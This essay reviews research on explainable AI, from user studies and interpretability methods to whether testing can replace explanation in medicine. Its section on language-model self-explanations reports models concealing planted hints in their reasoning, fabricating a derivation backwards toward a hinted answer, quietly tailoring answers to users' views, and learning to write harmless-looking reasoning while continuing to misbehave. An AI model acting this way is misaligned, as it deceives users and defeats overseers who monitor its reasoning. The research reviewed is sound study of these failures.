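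In many consequential decisions, however, people can verify little. A judge at a bail hearing cannot check whether the defendant will be arrested in the next two years, however clear the model's reasons are. Even when an explanation can prove one answer, it may not be able to prove the opposite. An open route proves that a maze has a way out, but a blocked route doesn't prove that there is none, because the AI may have overlooked another. Similarly, a heatmap can direct a doctor to a suspicious spot on a lung, but a blank one doesn't show that the lung is healthy.

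## Do explanations answer the questions people have?

Most experiments on decision-making took whatever explanations researchers could generate and measured their effect on people. Other critics start with what people want to know when they ask for an explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He concluded that most AI researchers were unaware of this work and relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

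### Why this rather than that

According to Miller, people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why something happened instead of something else they had in mind, which he calls the foil. The answer depends on the foil, as the earlier loan model illustrates. The model gives 70 points for a high income with little debt, 20 for a low income with little debt, and 50 to anyone with much debt. The bank lends to people who score at least 60, so it refuses an applicant with a low income and little debt. Her Shapley values are −7.5 for income and −12.5 for debt. From these values, she would think debt mattered most.

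But she may well want to know why the bank refused her and lent to her sister, who has equally little debt but a high income. That difference is due entirely to income. More debt would only have raised her score to 50, which is still too low. If she asks instead why she scored lower than her neighbour, who earns as little as she does but owes a lot, the difference is due entirely to debt. She can't get either answer from the Shapley values, because SHAP compares her with the average applicant rather than with her sister or neighbour.

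Developers can partly fix this by computing the Shapley values against the sister's record instead of the average, which gives income −50 and debt 0. But they need to know which comparison the applicant has in mind, so someone has to ask her.

Counterfactual explanations come closer to answering what people ask, because they mention a different outcome. Ma still distinguishes them from contrastive explanations, which answer "why not?", while counterfactuals answer "how to be that?". For example, a bank may have refused someone a loan because of a missed payment. He can't undo that, so the best advice on getting a loan may be to ask for a smaller one.

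People also select which causes to mention. A complete causal history of the refusal would include the bank's old loan records, its choice of 60 as the threshold and the applicant's entire career, but people expect to hear only one or two causes. Miller warns that cognitive biases influence which ones an explainer picks. A bank could also abuse this selection by truthfully mentioning a late payment while leaving out a postcode that affected the decision just as much.

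Miller argues that statistics alone make poor explanations, even when they are true. A loan applicant who is told "People with your income default more often" is left wondering why they do, and a model that only learned the correlation can't supply the cause.

Finally, explanation is social, and people adjust what they say to what they think the listener already believes. Our applicant will probably be surprised that owing little counted against her. A loan officer could notice her surprise and explain that the bank has no record of her repaying a loan, if that is the reason. A printed list of feature weights is the same for every reader and gives her no way to ask questions.

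Miller limits his survey mainly to everyday explanations of particular events. Regulators look for general patterns, so statistics may be the right answer for them. Most of his evidence also concerns explanations between people. He cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people will expect the same kind of explanation from machines because they assign human traits to machines.

According to Herrera, Freiesleben and König see a greater danger in shaping explanations to suit people's intuitions, because the explanations may then no longer match the model. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. A short, friendly, contrastive account of a refusal could easily be a justification unrelated to the model's computation. Miller's findings are therefore most useful for choosing which facts about a model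 to present, and they help only if someone has established those facts.

### Tools for the people who build them

In 2017, Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg had already found, in a small sample of papers on explainable AI, that researchers seldom cited or built on the social sciences. They called this "inmates running the asylum", adapting a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper. They argued that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation is useful to a layperson.

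In 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues published interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Most of the explanations in use at these organisations served engineers looking for faults in their own models, rather than the people affected by the models' outputs. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, see this as a sign that developers ignore end users. A kinder interpretation is that companies have some reason to keep doubtful explanations in-house, because customers can't test them as engineers can.

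Data scientists misread explanations too. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools and surveyed another 197. One tool computes SHAP values, and the other draws the curves of a generalised additive model, which is interpretable by design. The data scientists trusted both tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. So the "inmates" charge may understate the problem, because it assumes that explanations at least work for the experts who build them.

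To find out what else people ask, Vera Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers of AI products and published a bank of typical questions in 2020. The categories are theirs, while the examples here apply them to a loan:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Which past loans did the model learn from? |
| Output | What does a score of 20 mean? |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? |
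| How | How does it calculate scores in general? |
| Why | Why did I score 20? |
| Why not | Why didn't the bank approve my loan? |
| What if | What would I score with more debt? |
| How to be that | What would I have to change to get the loan? |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before I lost the loan? |

LIME and SHAP address only "why" questions, and counterfactual explanations mainly address "how to be that". Anyone with access to the model can answer "what if" by running it again with different inputs. Developers can answer the questions about data, output and performance in written documentation, without an explanation method.

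Experts and users also differ on which qualities an explanation should have. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) asked both groups to rate such qualities for several purposes. For decision support, participants favoured explanations that are easy to understand, can be acted on and make the model's uncertainty clear. Completeness and stability mattered less than they did for other purposes. Experts also considered interactivity one of the most important qualities, but end users did not. Miller describes explanation as a conversation, but people who explain things to each other this way may not want to do so with software.

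### What birdwatchers wanted

Liao's designers could only report their users' questions second-hand. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) directly interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Some were beginners and others ornithologists, and their knowledge of AI ranged from none to professional.

In a survey based on Liao's questions, most participants either knew the answers or were curious about them. But when asked, ten of the 20 said they wouldn't go far out of their way to find out. One preferred not to know because it would "ruin the mystique". Studies that only ask people which explanations they would like probably overestimate the demand.

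Everyone did want information that would help them use the app. Eight people wanted to know how confident it was. Others wanted it to mark where in a recording it had detected a particular species, or to specify the type of call, so that they could check the answer themselves. They made these requests before the team had shown them any explanations. The requests fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. Some users had already explored "what if" questions on their own by trimming a recording, removing the location or imitating a bird.

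The team then showed them three real identifications, one correct and two wrong, with four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What it showed | Typical reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Regions of the photo that counted | Too coarse, since it highlighted most of the bird |
| Examples | Similar photos from the training data | Easy to grasp, but vague about which features mattered |
| Concepts | Named features, such as a long beak, with numbers | Close to how birders teach, but the numbers confused people |
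| Prototypes | Parts of the photo matched with parts of other photos | The favourite of 14 people, though cluttered |

Some people complained that the heatmaps showed which regions were important but not why. Rudin makes the same objection, but these people had no stake in the academic debate.

Only seven participants mentioned deciding when to trust the app, which was DARPA's main purpose for explanations. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds without it. Four wanted to know how to take better photos or recordings, and one of them doubted that a heatmap would change how anyone takes a photo. Three, who all worked with AI, wanted to send corrections to the developers.

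These preferences are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models and drew the explanations themselves. Participants therefore judged what such explanations might look like, and the study could not test whether real ones would be faithful to the model. Two participants raised this problem when they asked whether the app would really recognise features first and then the bird, or whether a separate program would add the features afterwards. Freiesleben and König doubt that deep networks learn the same concepts as people, so users could like an explanation in birders' terms even if it misdescribed the model. Another participant worried that a convincing explanation of a mistaken identification would teach beginners the mistake.

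Users' wish to learn from the app may also be specific to this setting, since few borrowers, for example, want to become better at credit scoring. Kim and colleagues suspect that Merlin's users want to learn from it because it can do something most of them can't.

### Reasons outside the model

Even an explanation that suits its audience can leave out what matters if the model never had the relevant information. Upol Ehsan describes such a case in *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, published in The Gradient. A technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts find firewall ports that people had opened and forgotten to close. The system was accurate and explained its recommendations, but the analysts hardly used it. The company hired Ehsan because it assumed the system needed better explanations.

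Ehsan interviewed and observed the people involved and concluded that the problem was accountability. The analysts would take the blame if the AI was wrong, and they had no legitimate way to contest its recommendations, so ignoring it was the safest option. They wanted to see what their colleagues had done with similar recommendations. When the company added this information, Ehsan writes, use of the system rose dramatically. He gives no figures and is judging his own idea, so the story is better evidence that this kind of problem exists than that the remedy works.

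Ehsan and Riedl illustrate the point with an invented example. Aziz sells software, and an AI tool suggests a price for a client and lists the main features behind it, such as sales targets and what other clients pay. Aziz offers that price, and the client finds it too expensive and walks out. A pandemic had reduced the client's budget after the developers trained the model, so even a faithful explanation of the model could not have included the budget cut.

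Ehsan and Riedl propose "social transparency", a record of who did what with earlier recommendations, when and why. Aziz would have seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price, and that a director had sold at a loss because of the pandemic. They cite a study in which such records helped people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare judge when to trust it.

Rudin's interpretable models would not have helped Aziz either, because even a pricing formula he could read in full would have left out the same facts. A record of colleagues' choices is only as reliable as their judgement. If most of them rejected a price out of habit, showing everyone the record could spread the habit. Managers could also use the record to single out employees who overruled the AI, which would bring back the analysts' original problem.

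Ehsan and Riedl also want developers to show users the "seams" of a system, where its design assumptions don't match the setting in which people use it. Their example is a system trained on North American data and deployed in South Asia. They compare showing seams to mapping the spots in a house that have no Wi-Fi, which helps people make good use of an imperfect network. Describing a mismatch is much easier than faithfully explaining a deep neural network, if the developers know about the mismatch and admit it.

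### How often researchers ask people

Researchers could find such problems by testing their explanations on the intended users, but few do. Ashley Suh and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some kind of study with people. That figure may be too low, because a keyword search can miss studies that use other terms and the total includes papers that never claimed to help people understand anything. But even if the share were ten times higher, fewer than one paper in ten would include a human study.

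Many explanations are also too shallow for the questions people have. Robert Hoffman and colleagues (2023) devised a seven-level scale to rate how well explanations help users make sense of a system. When they applied it to recent work, they found that many systems still offered only hints such as feature lists and heatmaps. Users might want to know how the system works, why it did one thing instead of another, or what it can get wrong.

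Freiesleben and König reply that not every paper needs a human study. In Herrera's summary, they argue that researchers can use concepts and mathematics to settle what counts as an explanation of a model, but can only find out which explanations are good for a particular audience by testing people. Freiesleben and König also accept a purely formal evaluation if that type of explanation has already been tested on people.

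Much theoretical work does not need human participants. Bilodeau and colleagues, for example, used none to prove that SHAP can be uninformative about small changes in a feature. But a new heatmap method can rely on earlier human studies only if those studies exist and their results still apply. There are so few studies that many methods have little to rely on. The experiments on decision-making also show that the benefit of a heatmap can vary considerably between a factory and a clinic.

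Researchers who do run human studies have no common way to measure the results. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly) reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where participants tried to agree on reusable experiments. One participant, Timo Speith, had found 160 publications that together proposed nearly 250 criteria for evaluating explanations.

The seminar recommended measuring both how well people understand a system and how well they think they understand it. Someone who feels well informed but can't predict the system's next output may rely on it too much. To test understanding, researchers can ask people what the system did, why, and what it would do in a similar case.

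The right measures also depend on the purpose. An auditor who examines a hiring system needs faithful and stable explanations that cover as many cases as possible, but it doesn't matter whether the auditor makes better hiring decisions with the AI. If the aim is to improve a model, researchers should compare experts who correct it with explanations to experts who correct it without them, because the corrections might improve the model even if the explanations contribute nothing.

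In one proposed experiment, an AI classifies 20 tumour images, getting three wrong, and medical experts correct its classifications. The seminar left open whether to tell the experts the AI's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. The AI is right about only 85% of these images, so experts who believed the 95% figure would have good reason to check less carefully, and researchers might then blame the explanations for the experts' over-reliance.

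The seminar also identified questions that explanations of a model can't answer. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan, so an auditor has only partial evidence about whether its refusals were correct. An auditor also can't tell from an explanation of the model whether applicants received enough information about the process.

### Explaining to users or questioning the model

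Przemysław Biecek and Wojciech Samek (2024) attribute part of the confusion to researchers pursuing two different aims under one name. BLUE XAI explains outputs to people, for the sake of trust, ethics, law and responsible use. RED XAI examines the model, to find its faults or to learn something from a model that works well. Biecek and Samek consider RED XAI neglected and call for more of it. Herrera mentions one possible use, detecting inputs that differ from anything in the training data.

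The distinction between RED and BLUE XAI clarifies several of the disputes. Bhatt's interviews suggest that organisations mostly used explanations for RED purposes, while researchers often justify their work by BLUE purposes such as trust. The "inmates" criticism is damaging for BLUE XAI but has less force when developers build tools for other developers. Kaur's study of data scientists shows that RED tools also need testing with users, because a developer who misreads a chart may overlook a fault or try to fix something that was working.

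Herrera examines the two aims by audience, but the same audience can have both. An applicant who contests a refusal is questioning the model, although she isn't a developer. The birdwatcher who wanted to report a wrongly matched piece of tree by tapping on it was also questioning the model.

Herrera also proposes three ways to judge how mature explainability is:

- Practicality is whether explanations work on real problems. He finds many applied studies, for instance in healthcare and finance, but no method for using explanations widely.
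- Governance covers the rules, processes and standards that ensure that AI systems are explainable, including ways to measure whether they are.
- Auditability is whether someone can assess and verify a system's algorithms, data and design.

A system can do well on one of Herrera's three headings and badly on another. For example, a bank's loan officers might find the system's explanations useful while nobody outside the bank can check them. But the headings are broad, and Herrera doesn't say how well a system must do to pass.

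*A Maturity Model for Practical Explainability in Artificial Intelligence-Based Applications* (Muñoz-Ordóñez, Cobos, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) rates how practical an application's explainability is on four levels: operational, justified, formalised and managed. At the lowest level, developers use ready-made software without giving much thought to explainability. At the higher levels, they build explanation into each stage of a system's life and adapt it to end users. The team rated 13 published applications and found them widely spread across the levels. The scale can therefore distinguish between applications, but someone would need to check whether users of the highly rated ones get better answers to their questions to know if a high rating is worth having.

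## Do language models that explain themselves escape these objections?

A language model can explain its own answers in ordinary words. Researchers call this a self-explanation, and it seems to meet most of Miller's criticisms. A loan applicant who asks a chatbot why the bank refused her but lent to her sister gets a reply about that comparison, in terms she knows, and can keep asking questions until she is satisfied.

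Ehsan and Riedl think verbal explanations can be useful even when nobody has looked inside the model. People put their thoughts into words without knowing which neurons produced them, and others can still act on those words. By analogy, a program could learn to give useful advice about a black box just from its inputs and outputs.

But fluent text also makes errors hard to notice. When Ehsan had ChatGPT summarise one of his own papers, it invented the authors' names, which he noticed at once, and gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, which he almost missed. He could check the summary against the paper, but someone reading a model's account of its own reasoning has nothing to check it against.

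In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation seems sensible, whether it is faithful, and whether it helps its reader. Self-explanations usually seem sensible. The evidence on their faithfulness is much less favorable, and how much they help depends on what else the reader can see.

### Planted hints

Language models often give better answers if they first write out their reasoning step by step, known as a chain of thought. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to do this at length. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the methods or safety arguments depended on the text being a true account of the model's computation. The same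 was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

To test whether a model's written reasoning is a true account of how it reached its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the written reasoning mentions the hint.

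Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They included solved multiple-choice examples in their prompts and reordered the options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

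In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six types of hint, such as an answer the user seems to favour or one in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Accounts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

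*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint to test 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

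These percentages depend partly on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test can also be too harsh, because an explanation that omits one influence may describe the others correctly, or too lenient, because a model whose reasoning mentions every hint may still misdescribe everything else.

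Planted hints in exam questions are also unusual. In everyday use, a chatbot is more likely to pick up what its user would like to hear, from the user's message or from emails and notes it looks up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, built 5,000 such cases and tested 15 downloadable models on them. In one case, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model sees either a summary of the user's views or documents that reveal them.

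The answers followed the user's preference about half the time. The team then checked whether the reasoning included a decision to adapt the answer. For all 15 models, the reasoning included this decision less often when the preference came from something the model had looked up than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning also included it less often when the model had to infer the preference than when a summary gave it explicitly.

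Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for adapted answers. Given a random adapted answer and a random other one, it scored the adapted answer higher 71% to 73% of the time. Seeing the reasoning improved its performance by at most two percentage points. So even a careful reader would have learned little from the reasoning about whether the answering model was telling its user what they wanted to hear.

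### Adding 36 and 59

Another study from 2025, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. As Barez and colleagues recount, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by several routes at once. Some internal features estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Others worked out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together, they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. This is perhaps unsurprising, since its training data contain many descriptions of carrying but none of the model's internal features.

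Barez and colleagues expect such mismatches to persist because a language model computes many things in parallel, while a written explanation goes step by step and can follow only one route. They concede that much of the evidence comes from smaller models. Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the text. For example, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later use the correct value of 13 without noting the error.

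The explanation about carrying is unfaithful but can still be useful, because anyone can follow it to confirm that the sum is 95. Fok and Weld require little more than this of an explanation for someone deciding a single case. But it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues found a worse case when they gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. The researchers could see from the model's internal computation that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The explanation misdescribed the computation and gave the user a false reason to believe the answer.

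### Reasoning that a task requires

One reply to these findings is that the tasks were too easy. A model can add two small numbers without writing anything down, but for a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results to use later. The text is then part of the computation, so a reader should learn more from it than from a rationale added afterwards.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on small models. They took solutions that had led to the right answer and corrupted one step, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7 or inserting a claim that the correct option was impossible. They deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. If the final answer was now wrong, the model had presumably relied on the corrupted text. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

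| Type of question | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school mathematics, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the error, so its written steps had little effect. The type of corruption differed between the rows, but the pattern remained when Jia and Mu held it constant. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in the harder arithmetic tasks, 16 times the rate in school mathematics. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, similarly reports that models depend more on their written reasoning when a problem needs more computation or when developers have trained them to reason. Larger models without such training often bypassed their written reasoning.

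These results only partly support the reply. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by how often the model gets such questions right, so a "hard" question may be one about which the model knows too little to recognise a false statement. Among the exam subjects, the rate of wrong answers was highest for "global facts", at 53.7%, and such questions seem to call for knowledge more than for long reasoning. Even if a model does depend on its written steps, those steps may omit something that influenced them, such as a hint. Jia and Mu distinguish text that constrains the answer from text that describes the model's internal computation.

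Incomplete reasoning is good enough for some purposes. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that developers can learn a lot about a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, even if the reasoning is not entirely faithful. But they also found that models rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning learned to write it while continuing to misbehave, so reading the reasoning no longer revealed the misbehaviour. Training a chatbot to give explanations that users like could plausibly have a similar effect.

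### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's computation directly instead of relying on the model's own account. Mechanistic interpretability aims to do this by studying how the parts of a network together produce an output. Lindsey and colleagues used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, another 2025 paper from Anthropic. Researchers first train a "replacement model", which imitates some parts of the original with components that are easier to read. For a particular prompt, they then draw a graph of how these components influence one another and the answer.

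The replacement model is a proxy, so researchers still have to check whether the original works the same way. The team that studied the sum reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that its published examples are successes. This is a considerable achievement for models that nobody could previously follow, but the success rate is probably too low for a bank that needs to explain its decisions to every applicant.

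Most applicants couldn't use such a graph anyway. Ehsan and Riedl give the example of Nadeem, a high-school student who asked whether he could use ChatGPT for his homework, and doubt that knowing what activates neuron 2142 would help him. Outsiders also can't inspect the most widely used models, because companies run them on their own servers. The people who can use the method are mainly researchers and developers who want to find a model's faults or learn how it works.

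Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that even researchers should not expect much from mechanistic interpretability, because systems as complex as language models may have no accurate description short enough for a person to understand. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives this pessimism some support. In it, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues judged explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model will do when the input changes.

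The researchers began by collecting odd behaviour and editing the prompts to find its causes. Gemma-3-27B, for example, was asked to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but the code gives numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

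Karvonen and colleagues then showed such conversations to another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, it could use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. One tool's output included such a causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour.

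The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers deliberately trained a hidden quirk into a model for others to find. Naturally occurring behaviour may be harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that change a model's internal activity to see what happens, and they did not test circuit tracing. Their result therefore shows the limits of passively reading a model's internal states, but not whether experiments on those states would do better.

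They had more success in training models to predict their own behaviour. After a conversation, a model had to say whether its response would have been different if, for instance, the parameters had had other names. Training improved these predictions even for prompts from new sources and for planted hints. Training models to explain their behaviour freely gave mixed results. A yes-or-no prediction is a modest form of self-explanation, but anyone with access to the model can check it by editing the prompt.

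### What users do with explanations and sources

People who use a chatbot to look something up mostly want to know whether its answer is right. In an experiment published in 2025, Sunnie Kim, who had led the study of birdwatchers, and her colleagues found that written explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources or its explanation contradicted itself. A developer who removes contradictions from explanations without correcting the answers may therefore remove a useful warning.

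However, participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suspect that the links helped partly because the sources looked credible. In their own experiment, they put the evidence in the same window as the AI's answer and removed the sources' names.

Their 208 participants each judged eight claims. One was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict. A second group saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, for example because the documents disagreed. The third got no explanation. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research.

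| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. But people who had an explanation were less likely to open all the documents. Participants said they had based 67.8% of their decisions on the evidence and 51.8% on the explanation; they could name more than one source of information. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less.

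Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge an AI's output critically. This is plausible, but every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. The figures on what people used are also self-reported. Perhaps most tellingly, participants in the pilot study, who only had to say whether a claim was true and had unlimited time, often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the task so that people would engage with the AI's output.

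Documents can mislead people too. When the sources weren't named, some participants found evidence more credible if it contained statistics, although statistics alone don't make a source reliable. And if a chatbot has consulted many sources, users need a way to find the ones that mattered.

*Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services, proposes ranking the sources without asking the model. It compares this to an audit, in which the auditor examines a company's receipts instead of taking its word. The researchers' software scores each source mainly by how closely its content resembles the answer and the steps that led to it. In a demonstration, a career-advice system recommended that a fictional mathematics student become a policy analyst, and the student's social media profile had the highest score. When the researchers excluded the profile and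 ran the system again, it recommended data science.

The score measures how similar a source is to the answer, but a source can resemble an answer without having influenced it. Excluding the source and running the system again is a better test of influence, and users can do it themselves. Of the 50 students and AI professionals who tried the system, 92% said the ranking helped them understand and trust its recommendation. The study didn't measure whether they became better at rejecting bad recommendations.

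## Can testing a system replace explaining its decisions?

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against documents doesn't need a true account of how the model reached it. Similarly, if a system has been right in thousands of test cases, perhaps nobody needs to know why it gives a particular answer. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two sides of this dispute in medicine. On the Validation View, clinicians may use an opaque system's output once the system has met the standards for testing drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, they also need an explanation of why the system produced that output.

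### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued for validation in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Doctors can use such drugs responsibly because experience and trials show their effects.

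London also argues that medical theories are often less reliable than trial results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these people developed cancer and died more often than the control group. A doctor who insists on a plausible explanation may therefore choose the worse treatment.

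In the same way, a hospital that rejects a more accurate AI because it is opaque will miss diagnoses it could have made. London still wants regulators to approve each system only for specified tasks, much as they approve a drug for specified conditions. Developers would first have to test the system on varied populations and compare it with existing care in trials, then keep checking it in use.

According to Holm, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations can help people develop fair and reliable systems but can't justify a single prediction. A heatmap doesn't show what the network found in the highlighted area, so doctors have to guess, and they tend to assume that the network used whatever they would have noticed. The heatmap then reassures them without giving them any new reason to believe the prediction. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach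 to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* similarly reports that researchers who studied heatmaps for chest X-rays found them too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions.

Ghassemi had described related experiments in a 2020 talk, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises. Medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their decisions as much as it did those of non-experts. Ghassemi concluded that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs. Testing can often provide that information without explaining any individual case.

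### Certified by experts

Afroogh and colleagues developed this idea into a programme they call interactive AI. Experts in a field help build the system and agree on standard tests for it. Review panels apply the tests, certificates document the results, and audits track the system's accuracy in different settings. Other people then don't need to understand or trust the AI. They rely on it because an expert they trust has verified its output, just as patients take a prescribed drug because they trust their doctor and pharmacist. The team adds that society certifies professionals without being able to see inside their minds.

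The programme is still an outline. Its eight-step roadmap lists institutions to create, such as expert panels and certification frameworks, but does not specify the error rate at which a system should fail, how many cases a test needs, or whether an updated system needs a new certificate.

It also combines two different tasks. To certify a system, experts test it and then let others rely on its record. To verify an output, an expert checks the answer for a particular patient. Verification gives the patient more protection, but an expert who checks every answer properly may save little time, and one who rushes may adopt the AI's mistakes, as the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did when the AI was biased. No expert can verify some outputs, such as bail predictions, in time for the decision.

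The programme's advantage is clearer for systems in which several language models call on one another and on other software in an order nobody fixed beforehand. Afroogh and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations cannot reliably reconstruct what such a system did. They recommend keeping tamper-resistant logs and using software to enforce rules while the system runs. Investigators can learn from the logs which actions a model took, but not why it chose them.

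### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A trial measures average performance, which can hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 90% of the patients in a trial. One in ten has an implant that makes the model less accurate, and it is right for only 60% of these patients but 93.3% of the others. At a hospital where half the patients have the implant, the same model would be right only about 77% of the time.

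Drug trials have this problem too, since their participants often differ from the patients doctors later treat. But a model's trial results are less durable than a drug's. A drug is the same molecule in every hospital and acts on broadly similar bodies, whereas a model's output may also depend on the make of the scanner or how staff fill in forms. Ghassemi gives the example of a pandemic, which could make a model's predictions wrong before anyone updates it. Once the developer does update it, the original trial will have tested a version no longer in use.

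On the other hand, a developer can run a new version on thousands of old cases within hours, which a drug company can't do with a new molecule. This makes frequent retesting practical, although old cases cannot show how doctors will respond to the system or whether patients will benefit.

Existing tests often fall short of what London and Ghassemi ask for. Genin and Grote write in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that most studies are retrospective and take place outside clinical environments. The studies also tend to measure substitutes for what matters to patients, such as how often a model labels scans correctly instead of how many patients recover. American regulators have approved many AI systems on retrospective evidence alone. Better trials would correct this, but until they exist, a hospital can't assume "validated" means the same for an AI as for a drug.

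### Do explanations keep doctors in control?

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) consider the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. They think every system should be thoroughly tested, and that whether it also needs explanations is a separate question. Software that speeds up image reconstruction might not need them, but a tool that predicts complications might if doctors are supposed to assess its reasons.

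They also reject the comparison with drugs. They argue that AI calls for knowledge like that needed to operate an X-ray machine, which only specialists may do because it can fail in ways the operator has to control. But this comparison gives their argument only limited support, because radiographers learn how the machine works and fails but don't get a separate explanation for every image. The equivalent for AI would be training and documentation about a model's weaknesses, much of which would come from testing.

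They also argue that trials are slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial. This could save money and protect participants. But plausibility is an unreliable guide, since beta-carotene and radical mastectomy both seemed plausible until they were tested. A model that seems implausible might work, so a strange explanation is a better reason to investigate it than to reject it.

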